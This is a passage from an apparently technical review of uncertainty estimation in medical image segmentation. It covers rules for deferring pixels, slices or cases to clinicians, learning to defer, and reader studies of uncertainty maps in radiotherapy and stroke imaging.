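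False alarms are even less acceptable during live guidance. The second model in the colonoscopy study wrongly flagged 66 of 987 acceptable masks, or 6.7%. At 25 frames a second, that rate would produce between one and two false alarms every second. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the flags would probably come in bursts, and a developer could set the system to warn only after several flags in a row. Each extra frame would delay the warning by 40 milliseconds while the operator is still moving the instrument.

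## Passing a region or a case to a human

Unlike a flag, a deferral rule must specify what the software hands over, who receives it, how long that person has to respond, and what the team does if nobody answers. A radiotherapy department might send any doubtful target contour to the on-call oncologist, allow four minutes for a reply, and otherwise treat with the original plan. A stroke team might send the source images to the radiologist at the scanner, allow three minutes, and otherwise decide from the plain CT and the artery scan.

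The fallback for when time runs out must not depend on the doubtful mask. If the team uses the software's mask at that point, the rule has only flagged the problem and delayed the decision. Research on deferral in segmentation has so far dealt mostly with what to hand over, and much less with deadlines and fallbacks.

### Chow's rule

One way to decide what to hand over is to weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of asking. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* traces the idea of withholding uncertain predictions to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the cost of using a wrong output, and c the cost of a review. Using the output costs p × L on average, and sending it to a reviewer who is always right costs c. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

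p < c ÷ L

If L is 1, this becomes Chow's rule in its usual form: accept when the probability of error is below the cost of review.

Suppose a stroke team considers putting a core on the wrong side of the 70 ml limit 20 times as bad as interrupting the radiologist. The team should then call the radiologist when the chance of that error is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The invented patient with a reported core of 62 ml had a 30% chance of being over the limit, so the radiologist should look. For the patient with a reported core of 20 ml, the chance was about 1 in 2,300, so the team should carry on.

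Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, a review costs c + h × L, and the team should accept the output when

p < c ÷ L + h

If the reviewer is wrong in 10% of such cases, the threshold rises from 5% to 15%. If the software's typical error is 35 ml instead of 15 ml, the patient with a 20 ml core has an 8% chance of being over the limit. That justifies review by a perfect reader, but not by one with a 10% error rate. The relevant h is the reviewer's error rate on this kind of scan, because scans that are hard for the software are often hard for the radiologist too.

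The rule needs calibrated probabilities because it compares p with a fixed number. The penalty assigned to review also has to include any harm from the delay, and that harm differs between patients.

Applying Chow's rule to single voxels is harder, because a wrong voxel has no fixed cost and neighbouring voxels tend to be wrong together.

### Risk-coverage curves and review budgets

Few hospitals could estimate L, so researchers usually plot a risk-coverage curve instead. They rank the outputs by uncertainty, let the software accept the most certain ones, and calculate the error rate among those. The curve shows how this error rate (the risk) changes with the share accepted (the coverage). As coverage drops, the risk falls quickly if the ranking is good and stays the same if it is random.

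The usual curve doesn't show what reviewers do with the cases they receive. Suppose 10 of 100 masks are bad, most of them near the top of the uncertainty ranking, and the reviewer leaves a bad mask in 6% of the cases they receive.

| Cases deferred | Bad masks accepted | Error rate among accepted masks | Bad masks after review | Total bad masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.8% | 1.2 | 4.2 |
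| 40 | 1 | 1.7% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0 | – | 6 | 6 |

As more cases go to the reviewer, the error rate among accepted masks falls to zero, but total error is lowest at around 40 deferred cases. Beyond that, the reviewer mostly sees good masks and occasionally makes one worse.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, found this pattern with real doctors. Their software classified ovarian tumours on ultrasound, rather than outlining them, in 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors also assessed the scans, about 14 per case, so the researchers knew how doctors had answered the cases the software would have deferred. Software and doctors together did better than either alone, but performance fell once the software deferred more than a certain share of cases.

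At hospitals that had contributed no development data, the chosen threshold sent too few cases to the doctors. Doctors and software together still did better than either alone, and Konuk and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a small set of local cases and local doctors' answers. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected to the premise because a physician makes the final decision on every patient in cancer care. The reviewer wanted a test in which doctors read all the images and could use the software's answer as an aid when the software was confident.

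A review budget fixes the coverage in advance. A fixed threshold may leave the physician nothing to check in an easy scan and more than they have time for in a hard one. A fixed budget, such as 10% of each scan, makes the workload predictable, but the physician spends time on correct parts of easy scans and never sees some of the errors in hard ones. When the budget runs out, the software accepts outputs that Chow's rule would send for review. Unlike Chow's rule, a budget only needs the outputs to be ranked well by how likely they are to be wrong.

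### Three rules for deferring pixels

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, published in April 2026, compares three deferral rules on photographs of the retina, where the network's task is to outline blood vessels. A global rule defers every pixel above one uncertainty cut-off, which is the same for all images. An image-adaptive rule sets a separate cut-off for each image so that it always defers the same share, here the most uncertain quarter. A confidence-aware rule ranks the pixels by

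s = u × (1 − c), where c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

Here u is the pixel's uncertainty, p is the probability that it belongs to a vessel, and c is the network's confidence. In the paper's example, two pixels both have an uncertainty of 0.05. The one with a probability of 0.52 scores 0.048 and the one with a probability of 0.92 scores 0.008, so the borderline pixel goes to the reviewer first.

The study tested each rule with dropout (30 passes) and with test-time augmentation (six flips and rotations).

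| Uncertainty from | Rule | Pixels deferred | Error rate, all pixels | Error rate, accepted pixels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Global | 33.4% | 6.58% | 4.84% | 26.5% |
| Dropout | Image-adaptive | 25.0% | 6.58% | 3.79% | 42.4% |
| Dropout | Confidence-aware | 10.9% | 6.58% | 3.37% | 48.8% |
| Augmentation | Global | 13.2% | 6.40% | 2.87% | 55.1% |
| Augmentation | Image-adaptive | 25.0% | 6.40% | 1.31% | 79.5% |
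| Augmentation | Confidence-aware | 12.1% | 6.40% | 2.88% | 55.1% |

According to the paper's summary, deferring 12% of pixels removes 55% of errors, and deferring 25% removes about 80%. These figures are actually the fall in the error rate among the pixels the software keeps. The share of wrong pixels that reach the reviewer is slightly higher, at about 60% when 12% of pixels are deferred and 85% when 25% are.

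The choice of rule mattered most when the uncertainty estimate was poor. With dropout, the confidence-aware rule reduced errors nearly twice as much as the global rule while deferring a third as many pixels. With augmentation, which ranked errors much better, the two rules performed almost equally. The image-adaptive rule reduced errors by 79.5%, largely because it deferred twice as many pixels, 25% instead of 12%. About a third of the pixels in the 12% were wrong, compared with roughly an eighth of the additional pixels.

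The 80% figure is also uncertain. A separate table of fixed budgets gives at most 61% at a 20% budget and 75% at a 30% budget, which is hard to reconcile with 79.5% at 25%. The test set had only 20 images, and the thresholds were chosen using four other images.

Nobody reviewed the deferred pixels. The calculation leaves them out, which in effect assumes that a reviewer resolves every one. If a reviewer corrected 70% of the wrong pixels they received, errors in the whole image would fall by about 42% at the smaller budget and 59% at the larger one. The correct answer is also unclear for many pixels, because the images come from DRIVE, where the two annotators disagreed with each other nearly as often as the network was wrong. Outlining retinal vessels isn't urgent, so the study had no deadline and didn't need a fallback.

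The paper argues that deferral stays reliable on unfamiliar images. The ranking of errors was nearly as good on photographs from two other collections (AUROC 0.846 and 0.835) as on the original one (0.850). But when the researcher added slight noise and blur, the Dice coefficient fell from 0.764 to 0.517 and the image-adaptive rule's error reduction from 45.6% to 7.9%. The paper recommends checking the AUROC on a few labelled local images and flagging whole images instead of pixels if it is below about 0.70.

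### Training the referral rule on an expert's answers

All three rules depend only on the network. They would defer a pixel on a blurred edge, where an expert could only guess, as readily as one that an expert could label at a glance. Developers using a method called learning to defer also train the referral rule on the expert's past answers, so that it can predict where the expert is likely to do better than the network.

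For this, every training image needs a reference mask and the expert's own mask. The aim is to minimise

loss = share of pixels kept and mislabelled by the network + share passed on and mislabelled by the expert

This loss jumps whenever a pixel's assignment changes, so developers train with a smooth substitute. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to individual pixels. Its network gives each pixel one score for keeping the network's label and one for each available expert. Training raises an expert's score where that expert's mask matches the reference and lowers it where it doesn't. It also raises the network's score where the network is right. In use, each pixel goes to the network or expert with the highest score. Further terms in the loss discourage scattered deferrals, too many deferrals, and sending everything to the same expert. With one expert, the extra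 computation took less than a millisecond per image.

No clinician corrected anything during these experiments. For part of the data, the researchers generated the expert's masks by computer, setting their accuracy at 92% inside the structure and 98% in the background and at the boundary. For the rest, they copied labels from outlines that clinicians had drawn earlier into every pixel that the network deferred.

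The table gives Dice coefficients with one expert. The ordinary network is MedSAM, retrained for each task. PatchCorr, an earlier method, sends the most uncertain square patches to the same expert. The researchers let it send the same share that DeferredSeg deferred.

| Structure | Source of expert's mask | Ordinary network | PatchCorr | DeferredSeg | Pixels deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | Computer | 0.862 | 0.922 | 0.971 | 4.3% |
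| Liver tumour | Computer | 0.592 | 0.654 | 0.910 | 0.5% |
| Pancreas | Computer | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.957 | 0.7% |
| Kidney | Clinician | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.945 | 3.2% |
| Liver | Clinician | 0.931 | 0.924 | 0.936 | 1.6% |
| Brain | Clinician | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.867 | 1.3% |
| Prostate | Clinician | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.967 | 1.3% |

The comparison with PatchCorr suggests that a learned rule makes better use of the same human-review budget, although some of the advantage may come from choosing single pixels instead of square patches.

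The gains were much larger with computer-generated experts, probably in part because those experts were unrealistically accurate at boundaries, where human annotators tend to disagree most and where DeferredSeg tended to defer. The clinician results for the kidney and liver also look better than they should, because the expert was one of the three clinicians whose consensus served as the reference. The expert's own kidney masks scored 0.996 against that consensus.

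The brain and second prostate collections kept the expert separate from the reference, but they contain only 39 and 55 images. The prostate result is still the best support for the method. The clinician's masks scored 0.837 and the network's scored 0.948, but the combination scored 0.967. The rule apparently identified places where the clinician was right and the network was wrong.

The small shares of deferred pixels are less impressive than they look, because most of a scan is background. If a CT slice shows an area of 40 by 40 cm, 0.5% of it is about 8 cm², or a circle about 3 cm across, which could cover an entire liver tumour.

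Performance at an unfamiliar hospital was weaker. Tian and colleagues trained on prostate scans from three centres and tested on a fourth, rotating through all four. With one computer-generated expert, the gain over the ordinary network was only 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11 in the main test. The network also deferred fewer pixels, about 2% instead of 4%. Like the ovarian software at unseen hospitals, it probably deferred too little. With three experts, the gain was 5 to 12 points.

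It is also unclear how good the segmentation would be if the expert didn't answer. The network still labels every pixel, but in the main prostate test the network's part of the system scored 0.828, below the ordinary network's 0.862. In a separate experiment on the same collection, it scored 0.961. A hospital would need to know which score to expect before using the network's mask without the expert.

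### Two clinicians and a sorted list of slices

Radiotherapy physicians check contours slice by slice, so a natural alternative is to defer individual slices. *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy* (Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues, 2024) presents software that sorts each organ's slices with the most worrying first. A radiation oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist from a Dutch proton therapy centre tried it on head-and-neck scans, with a five-minute limit. They marked the slices they would edit but didn't edit them.

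Without the sorting, both clinicians scrolled through neighbouring slices, one from the bottom up and the other mostly from the top down. They often went back a slice or two to check an error that extended over several. With the sorting, the oncologist complained that "jumping between slices is not logical" and worked through the list in reverse. The technologist followed the sorted order at times and then went back to scrolling. Both found jumping around tiring because they lost their sense of the organ's shape. For all three organs measured, the oncologist reached the high-priority slices later than a random order would have.

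The clinicians chose how the software ranked the slices by weighting the network's uncertainty, the radiation dose and an estimate of the error. The error estimate was exact because the researchers had calculated it from the reference contours, but they told the clinicians only that an automatic method had produced it. The oncologist gave it a weight of 10% and the technologist gave it none. Both gave at least half the weight to the dose, which they knew from daily work. There were only two participants, and they might have chosen different weights with more practice than their one-hour sessions allowed.

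To estimate the time savings, the researchers simulated a clinician reviewing six organs in 42 patients. The simulated clinician took an average of 4.2 seconds to check a slice and one second to correct every 10 pixels. In the first version, the clinician checked every slice in order. In the second, the clinician checked only slices that contained an error, worst first. In the third, the clinician checked only slices where the maximum dose exceeded the organ's limit. The researchers ran the sorted versions twice, once with no penalty for jumping between slices and once with a penalty of 4 seconds per slice.

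| Slices checked | Average number | Errors seen | Total time, no penalty | Total time, 4 s penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in order | 140 | 100% | 1,036 s | – |
| Those with errors | 98 | 100% | 855 s | 1,233 s |
| Those with high dose | 96 | 68% | 659 s | 1,031 s |

Sorting by error saved three minutes without the penalty but added more than three minutes with it. It breaks even at about 1.9 extra seconds per slice, which leaves the clinician little time to work out where in the organ they are. This is also a best case, because the simulation used the true errors. Real uncertainty estimates would miss some bad slices and flag some good ones.

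Sorting by dose still broke even with the 4-second penalty, but only because the clinician didn't see a third of the errors. In the brainstem, they saw only 20% of the errors. Skipping these errors may be harmless if the dose there is low, but Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues say this would need to be shown first. In an adaptive session, the new dose doesn't exist until the contours are final, so the software would have to use the earlier plan's dose or, as the paper suggests, the distance to the tumour. The study covered only healthy organs, and the researchers expect clinicians to be less willing to skip slices of the tumour.

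### What a clinician can review in five minutes

Single pixels are the least practical unit to defer, although they seem the most efficient. In the retinal study, 12% of an image was about 31,700 pixels, and roughly 10,000 of those were wrong. At the editing speed in the Delft simulation, correcting the wrong pixels would take 17 minutes, not counting the time to find them.

Joining neighbouring pixels into regions lets the clinician answer one question per region, such as whether a bulge belongs to the tumour. Tian and colleagues built a prototype screen that highlights the region assigned to each expert and accepts corrections only there. An expert who notices an error just outside the region would need another way to fix it. The researchers haven't measured how long clinicians take with the prototype.

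At 4.2 seconds per slice, a reviewer can look at 71 slices in five minutes, about half of the 140 in the simulation, with no time left for editing. If each jump to a slice adds 4 seconds, the reviewer can look at 36.

Clinicians can scroll as usual when they are given a whole organ, or an unbroken run of slices through it, to review. In the simulation, checking and correcting took an average of 175 seconds for the left parotid gland and 111 seconds for the left submandibular gland, so five minutes would cover those two of the six organs. The whole organ is probably the most usable unit in online adaptive radiotherapy, if the software picks the organs where an error would change the dose most. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues also suggest offering blocks of neighbouring slices, but they didn't test this.

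In stroke, it makes sense to defer the whole case, because nobody edits a perfusion map voxel by voxel. A radiologist can use the source images and the head-movement graph to decide whether to trust the core volume. Deferring the whole case also discards the correct parts of the mask, but this matters less when the decision depends on one or two volumes.

During live guidance, there is no time for anyone other than the operator to review a doubtful part of the frame. The software can still remove the segmentation colour from that part, leaving the operator to judge it from the greyscale image already on the screen.

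## Showing uncertainty to the clinician

One of the simplest ways to show uncertainty is to remove the colour from an ultrasound overlay wherever the model is unsure. This tells the anaesthetist only where not to rely on the software. Stroke and radiotherapy teams can stop and study a still image, so their displays can include more detail. Only a few experiments have tested whether the extra detail improves what clinicians do.

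### What each display is for

The reading times in this table are rough estimates, because the experiments timed whole reviews and not the reading of the display alone.

| Display | Question it answers | Rough reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Label per structure, such as a red or green light | Do I need to check this organ at all? | A second or two per organ |
| Two-level highlight | Which parts of the outline should I check? | About 4 seconds per slice |
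| Colour map over the image | How unsure is the model at each point? | More than 4 seconds per slice |
| Several plausible contours | Where else could the edge be? | More than 4 seconds per slice |
| Range for a volume | Could the true volume be on the other side of the limit? | A few seconds per patient |
| Note on dose | Would an error here change the treatment? | A few seconds per organ |

At 4 seconds per slice, the figure from the head-and-neck simulation, a physician needs nearly ten minutes to read highlights on all 140 slices. Reading six lights, one for each organ, takes about ten seconds, but if a light is red, the physician still has to find the problem.

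A colour map holds the most information. *Fully automated segmentation of clinical target volume in cervical cancer* shows a typical one over an MRI scan, running from blue, where the model is confident, to red, where its outline may not match an expert's. The centre of the target is blue, and the uncertainty rises towards the edge. Even a good mask tends to have an uncertain rim, so the clinician has to look for a rim that is wider than usual or for uncertainty in an unexpected place.

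The colours showing uncertainty need a fixed scale. If the software rescaled them for each patient, the least certain voxel in an easy scan would look as red as the least certain one in a failed scan. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) prevented this in their experiment by adding a small block with the highest uncertainty they expected, 0.5, at the bottom of every slice.

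Clinicians also need to know what the map's values mean. On the Lund map, each value is the standard deviation of ten networks' probabilities, so 0.5 means that about half the networks confidently include the voxel and the rest confidently exclude it. *TwinTrack* (Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues, 2026) addresses pancreatic cancer, where experts often draw different outlines. It calibrates its map so that each value estimates the share of experts who would label the voxel as tumour. A value near 1 on this map means the voxel is almost certainly tumour, but values on the Lund map can't get that high.

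A two-level highlight applies a cut-off to the same values. If the cut-off is 0.2, a voxel at 0.19 looks as safe as one at 0.01. Having only two levels makes the display quick to read, but someone has to choose the cut-off, which is as difficult as choosing one for a flag.

Showing several plausible contours is most useful where a tumour's edge is blurred. If the tumour fades out over 4 mm, a tight outline and a generous one show the oncologist the choice more directly than a red band marking the uncertain area. Several contours don't help if they all leave out the same piece of tumour.

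If the software showed how correcting a contour would change the radiation dose, a physician could skip errors that wouldn't affect the treatment. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the software would have to predict that change before the new plan exists. *Predicting the dosimetric impact of local manual adjustments to organ of interest* (van Aalst, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) works on this problem for head-and-neck cancer.

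### Sixteen clinicians grade ten displays

Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues reported what clinicians at four Dutch and Belgian hospitals wanted to see in *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy* (2024). All the hospitals already used automatic contouring, but most participants had never come across uncertainty estimation. They discussed the idea in one session, and in a second they graded ten displays from 0 to 5, using written descriptions and example pictures. The stated total is sixteen clinicians, ten radiation oncologists and six radiation therapists, but the paper's list of participants has nineteen entries.

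The table shows six of the ten. A high score for training means that the clinicians expected to need little of it.

| Display | Overall score | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| Outline in two colours, confident and not confident | 3.87 | 3.53 |
| Red or green light for the whole structure | 3.23 | 3.73 |
| Outline in graded colours | 3.20 | 2.67 |
| Graded colour map of the outline and its surroundings | 3.11 | 2.50 |
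| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 | 2.23 |
| Percentage for the whole structure | 1.73 | 2.17 |

The clinicians liked a two-level highlight on the outline itself best. A two-level version of the colour map, which marks an area around the outline, wasn't among their top four. So they seem to have liked seeing the warning on the line they would edit, as well as having only two levels.

Many of the clinicians said they had a "binary mind". They thought graded values would leave room for interpretation, so two colleagues could act differently on the same percentage. If they had to use percentages, they wanted an agreed value above which to trust the model, which turns the percentage back into a two-level display. A single figure for a whole organ, such as 73%, did worst, probably because it doesn't show where the model is uncertain or suggest what to do.

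Several groups proposed a combination that wasn't on the list, in which the software would first show one light per structure and only a red light would open the detailed highlight. This suits adaptive treatment, where the physician could skip the organs with a green light. The grades didn't differ significantly between ordinary planning and adaptive treatment, although participants said in discussion that they wanted different displays for the two.

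Clinicians disagreed about how to show dose. A light per slice with added dose lines scored only 1.79, and some clinicians complained of too much information. Others wanted the software to include the dose in the light, so that an uncertain contour stays green if editing it wouldn't change the dose meaningfully. That would be quick to read, but green would then have two meanings, and a physician who later reuses the contour for a different plan might mistake an uncertain contour for a reliable one.

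Most participants also liked the idea of an alternative contour from another model, provided it covered the whole structure. But they wanted the software to pick the better contour, because they thought choosing would waste time. The physician would then see only one contour, with no indication of where else the edge might be.

Participants gave opinions about pictures and did not use the displays to correct contours. Some discussed the options while grading, and some gave only scores of 0 or 5. Preferences also vary with the options researchers offer. Rogowski and colleagues cite an earlier test by De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues, in which oncologists preferred a tumour probability map to single contours and chose a rainbow colour scale for it. Eighteen medical professionals in Switzerland gave uncertainty marks on hand-drawn contours a median of 8 out of 10 for usefulness in a survey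 reported in *Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours using eye-tracking and image-derived features*. Clinicians like the idea, but researchers need to measure their work with and without the display to find out whether it helps them.

### Four oncologists in Lund

Rogowski and colleagues tested uncertainty maps with four experienced radiation oncologists at Skåne University Hospital, using MRI scans of 35 prostate cancer patients. They trained ten networks to outline the clinical target volume (here the prostate) and another ten to outline the rectum, using data from 434 earlier patients at the same hospital. Each oncologist first corrected both contours for all 35 patients without an uncertainty map. At least four weeks later, they started again from the same unedited contours, this time with the map. They worked in the hospital's usual planning software and could fade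 the map in and out over the scan.

The software's contours were already good. Without the map, the median Dice coefficient between them and the oncologist's corrected versions was between 0.97 and 0.99.

Each oncologist also rated how confident they were in their final contours. In the table, "no clear change" means the difference wasn't statistically significant.

| Oncologist | Median time without map | Time saved with map | Confidence in prostate contour | Confidence in rectum contour |
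|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (own estimate) | None reported | No clear change | No clear change |
| C | 4.5 min | 0.7 min (15%) | No clear change | No clear change |
| D | 7.0 min | 1.0 min (14%) | Lower | Lower |
| E | 6.0 min | 2.0 min (33%) | Higher | Higher |

Oncologist B estimated 7 minutes per patient for both rounds instead of timing the work, so only the other three oncologists provide evidence about speed. With the map, the oncologists as a group were slightly less confident in their prostate contours and rated the software's rectum contours slightly lower, although those contours hadn't changed. Rogowski and colleagues consider both differences too small to matter clinically.

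The researchers then counted the voxels that each oncologist had added or removed, and sorted them by uncertainty. They had expected the map to draw attention to the uncertain areas. For the prostate, editing changed most where uncertainty was lowest, between 0 and 0.1. The oncologists edited half as many voxels there in the second round. For the rectum, there was no clear trend.

For one patient, for example, oncologist B changed the prostate contour considerably in the first round (a Dice coefficient of 0.91 with the software's version) but left it almost alone in the second (0.98). For another patient, oncologist E's second contour included a piece of rectum that E had left out in the first round, and the map showed high uncertainty there. The study compared the edited contours with the software's and not with an independent reference, so it can't show which versions were better.

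Three oncologists found the map helpful, but Oncologist D did not. Even so, D's ratings changed more than anyone's, and D worked faster in the second round. A clinician's opinion of a display is evidently a poor guide to what happens when they use it.

### Six clinicians and ten rectal cancer patients

The second experiment separated the effect of the map from the effect of session order. Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, started with ten patients for whom five clinicians had each drawn the target by hand. For each patient, they picked one of the five contours at random, presented it as the software's, and made the uncertainty map from the differences between the five. The six participants believed that a neural network had produced both the contour and the map.

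In this unusual design, the colours showed where experts had disagreed. This has an advantage over using a real network's uncertainty map, which may be badly calibrated and could therefore cause a disappointing result.

According to the summary in the ESTRO congress book, each participant edited the same ten contours in two sessions two months apart. In each session, five came with a map and five without, in random order. The researchers counterbalanced the conditions, so neither had the advantage of always coming second.

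| Comparison | Median editing time |
|---|---|
| Without map | 4.1 min |
| With map | 4.2 min |
| First session | 6.2 min |
| Second session | 3.4 min |

The uncertainty map did not measurably change the time taken or the amount of editing. The second session was 45% faster than the first, and editing fell from 3.0 to 1.1 cm³. In questionnaires and interviews, participants attributed their behaviour to workload, mood, memory of the earlier session, a tendency to stay close to the given contour, and practice with the task. They had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm what they already thought. Some thought the maps might be useful for poor contours if they could come to trust them.

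The study is too small to exclude a modest benefit. It compared about 60 edits made with a map with about 60 made without one, and the published spread of editing times is 3.3 minutes. If that is a standard deviation, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.2 minutes either way. The true margin may be narrower because the same people edited the same patients in both conditions. Still, the study could have missed a saving of 0.7 or 1 minute, like those of oncologists C and D, though probably not a saving of 2 minutes.

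### Practice or the map?

In Lund, the oncologists always worked without the map first and with it second. Participants in the rectal cancer study were 45% faster in their second session whether or not they had a map, so practice alone could account for the 14% to 33% time savings in Lund. Oncologist D's result fits this explanation, because D was a minute faster with the map despite not finding it useful. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a practice effect.

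Practice may have mattered less in Lund, where the oncologists had already corrected contours for 35 patients in familiar software by the end of the first round, while participants in the rectal cancer study had edited only ten contours. Repetition alone doesn't explain why the Lund oncologists edited less of the prostate but no less of the rectum. The map doesn't explain this difference either, because both organs had one.

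The rectal cancer experiment is the better test of whether a map saves time, because its design separates the effect of the map from the effect of practice. The Lund experiment had more patients and used real network uncertainty, and its pattern of edits suggests that maps influence clinicians. Together they give little support for buying a colour map to save minutes at the treatment console. Both used good contours, which had few errors to find. The Lund study excluded patients with metal hip implants, a known cause of bad contours, and its scans came from the same hospital as the training data. A map might be more useful on an unfamiliar scan with a serious contour error, but neither experiment tested that.

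### Fewer edits in the calm areas

Suppose the Lund map did cause oncologists to make fewer edits where uncertainty was low. This is good only if the software was right in those areas. Many edits only move a contour within the range where competent clinicians differ, and skipping them saves time without harming the patient.

Suppose an oncologist normally makes 100 corrections in low-uncertainty areas, of which 95 are matters of taste and 5 repair real errors. If the uncertainty map leads the oncologist to skip half of them at random, about 47 of the skipped corrections were unnecessary, but two or three real errors stay in the plan. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how serious those errors are, and one could be a small tumour that the network missed with high confidence.

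Van Lente (2026) found that uncertainty correlated with the Dice coefficient in MRI-guided radiotherapy for prostate cancer. But a correlation across patients doesn't establish that a particular blue area in one patient's scan is segmented correctly.

The map can also show little uncertainty where the software's contour departs from a hospital's own practice. The Lund networks were trained on contours by local oncologists that left out the seminal vesicles, two small glands behind the prostate. If another hospital used the networks and wanted part of the vesicles in the target, the map could show little uncertainty over tissue that the hospital's oncologists ought to add. Rogowski and colleagues warn of this overconfidence and say that the benefit of relying on the map depends on the training data matching local practice. One of their oncologists worried that inexperienced colleagues might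 hesitate to edit outside the coloured region.

Neither study measured this directly. An experiment could do so by planting known errors in low-uncertainty areas and counting how many clinicians leave them in, with and without the map.

### More trust in the same software

A third experiment, published in July 2026, appears more favourable to uncertainty maps. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians judged the software's outlines of infected tissue on MRI scans of 30 patients. Each physician saw 15 patients with an uncertainty map and 15 without. With the map, average trust in the segmentation rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among junior doctors, by 0.9 points, and least among the most senior, by 0.4, though each level had only three physicians.

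More trust is an improvement only if the segmentation is accurate. The researchers chose ten good, ten middling and ten poor outlines. A useful map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, but the paper reports only average trust. The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher when a map was present (3.7 versus 3.4), although a map doesn't change the outline. Some of this difference could be due to chance, because each physician saw different patients in the two conditions.

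Five of the 30 outlines were obvious failures, and the map marked the wrong region in four of them. The study doesn't report how many of these failures the physicians noticed, with or without the map, or whether they would have corrected them. So we can't tell whether physicians saved 6 seconds because the map helped them find problems sooner or because it reassured them and they looked less carefully.

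### Emergency imaging

No published reader study appears to have tested an uncertainty display in emergency imaging. Several studies come close.

Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, built software that sorts emergency head CTs by the probability of bleeding or another urgent problem, excluding fresh strokes caused by a clot. The software gives each slice a probability. A scan goes in the high-probability group if three or more slices score 0.9 or above, and in the low-probability group if no more than one slice scores above about 0.6. Scans in between are labelled "No Prediction" to show that the result is uncertain.

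| Label | Scans | Scans with an urgent finding |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | 103 | 94 (91%) |
| No prediction | 168 | About 54 (32%) |
| Low probability | 729 | 43 (6%) |

The middle category would be worth showing to a radiologist, since nearly a third of its scans had an urgent finding. Many of the rest had artefacts or changes from earlier surgery. But the low-probability group still contained 43 urgent findings, most of them small bleeds, and a radiologist who read those scans less carefully because of the label might miss some. The radiologists in this study read the scans without seeing the labels, so we don't know whether that would happen.

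Stroke researchers have mostly compared reading scans with and without AI software. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, readers looked for blocked brain arteries with and without a commercial program. With the program, they were more accurate and more confident, and they felt the need for a second opinion half as often. They also recommended thrombectomy without further imaging in 26% of cases, compared with 20% without the program. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* made a similar comparison, with five readers and 250 MRI cases chosen to include many small strokes. Showing the software's uncertainty might lead readers to seek second opinions again in the cases that need them, but neither study tested this.

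*Clinical Uncertainty in Large Vessel Occlusion ischemic stroke (CULVO)* (Diestro, Fahed and colleagues, 2024) is a protocol for testing whether automated perfusion results change how well clinicians agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. A natural addition would be a third set of the same cases, with a range shown around each volume.

### A range around a stroke volume

Until someone runs such a test, the case for showing a range rests on arithmetic and on what happened in radiotherapy. Take the invented patient with a reported core of 62 ml, and suppose that they arrive ten hours after onset at a hospital that still applies the DEFUSE 3 limits. If the software's errors have a standard deviation of 15 ml, the 90% range is

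62 ± 1.645 × 15, or about 37 to 87 ml

The neurologist can see at once that the 70 ml limit lies inside the range, so the reported volume doesn't establish which side of the limit the core is on. For the patient with a reported core of 20 ml, the range is 0 to 45 ml, all below the limit, so the neurologist has no reason to spend time on the volume. If the standard deviation is really 35 ml, the first patient's range becomes 4 to 120 ml, which accurately reflects the uncertainty in the measurement but is nearly useless as an estimate.

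Clinicians can also use a 90% range to decide when to defer. If its upper end is above 70 ml, the chance of a core larger than 70 ml is above 5%, the threshold for calling the radiologist in the earlier example. With a standard deviation of 15 ml, this happens when the reported core is above about 45 ml.

Ranges for the separate measurements can still mislead, because a patient must meet all three DEFUSE 3 criteria together. Suppose the first patient's underperfused region is 150 ml. The mismatch ratio is 4.1 with a core of 37 ml but falls to 1.7, below the required 1.8, with a core of 87 ml. At that upper end of the range, the patient fails two criteria at once. A single probability that the patient meets all three would be easier to use than three ranges that the neurologist has to combine.

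A range also leaves room for interpretation, which is what the radiotherapy clinicians disliked about graded displays. A neurologist can focus on whichever end supports the decision they already favour, 37 ml for treating or 87 ml for not treating. A two-level label, "clear of the limit" or "too close to call", would avoid this and take a second to read. It would be useful only if the neurologist had another source to consult, such as the source images, the plain CT or the radiologist at the scanner.

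If neurologists respond to a range as the Lund oncologists may have responded to the map, the main effect will be that they check the volumes of safe-looking patients less. For most patients, that is the purpose of the range. But perfusion packages with a fixed 30% rule have no network uncertainty, so the range's width would have to come from errors in earlier patients, and it wouldn't widen for a patient who moved. The 79-year-old man whose core came back as 0 ml would get a range of about 0 to 25 ml, well below the limit, even though his scan had failed. The software should therefore withhold the range whenever its checks for head movement or dye timing raise a warning.

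## Why reviewers leave errors uncorrected

Flags, deferral rules and uncertainty displays rely on clinicians to correct a wrong outline once they look at it. In a 2026 experiment in Essen, Germany, physicians reviewed wrong outlines on scans of bladder cancer patients and removed less than a third of the error on average. They may have trusted the software too much, looked carelessly, or judged that a blurred scan didn't justify a bigger change, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

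### Telling the causes apart

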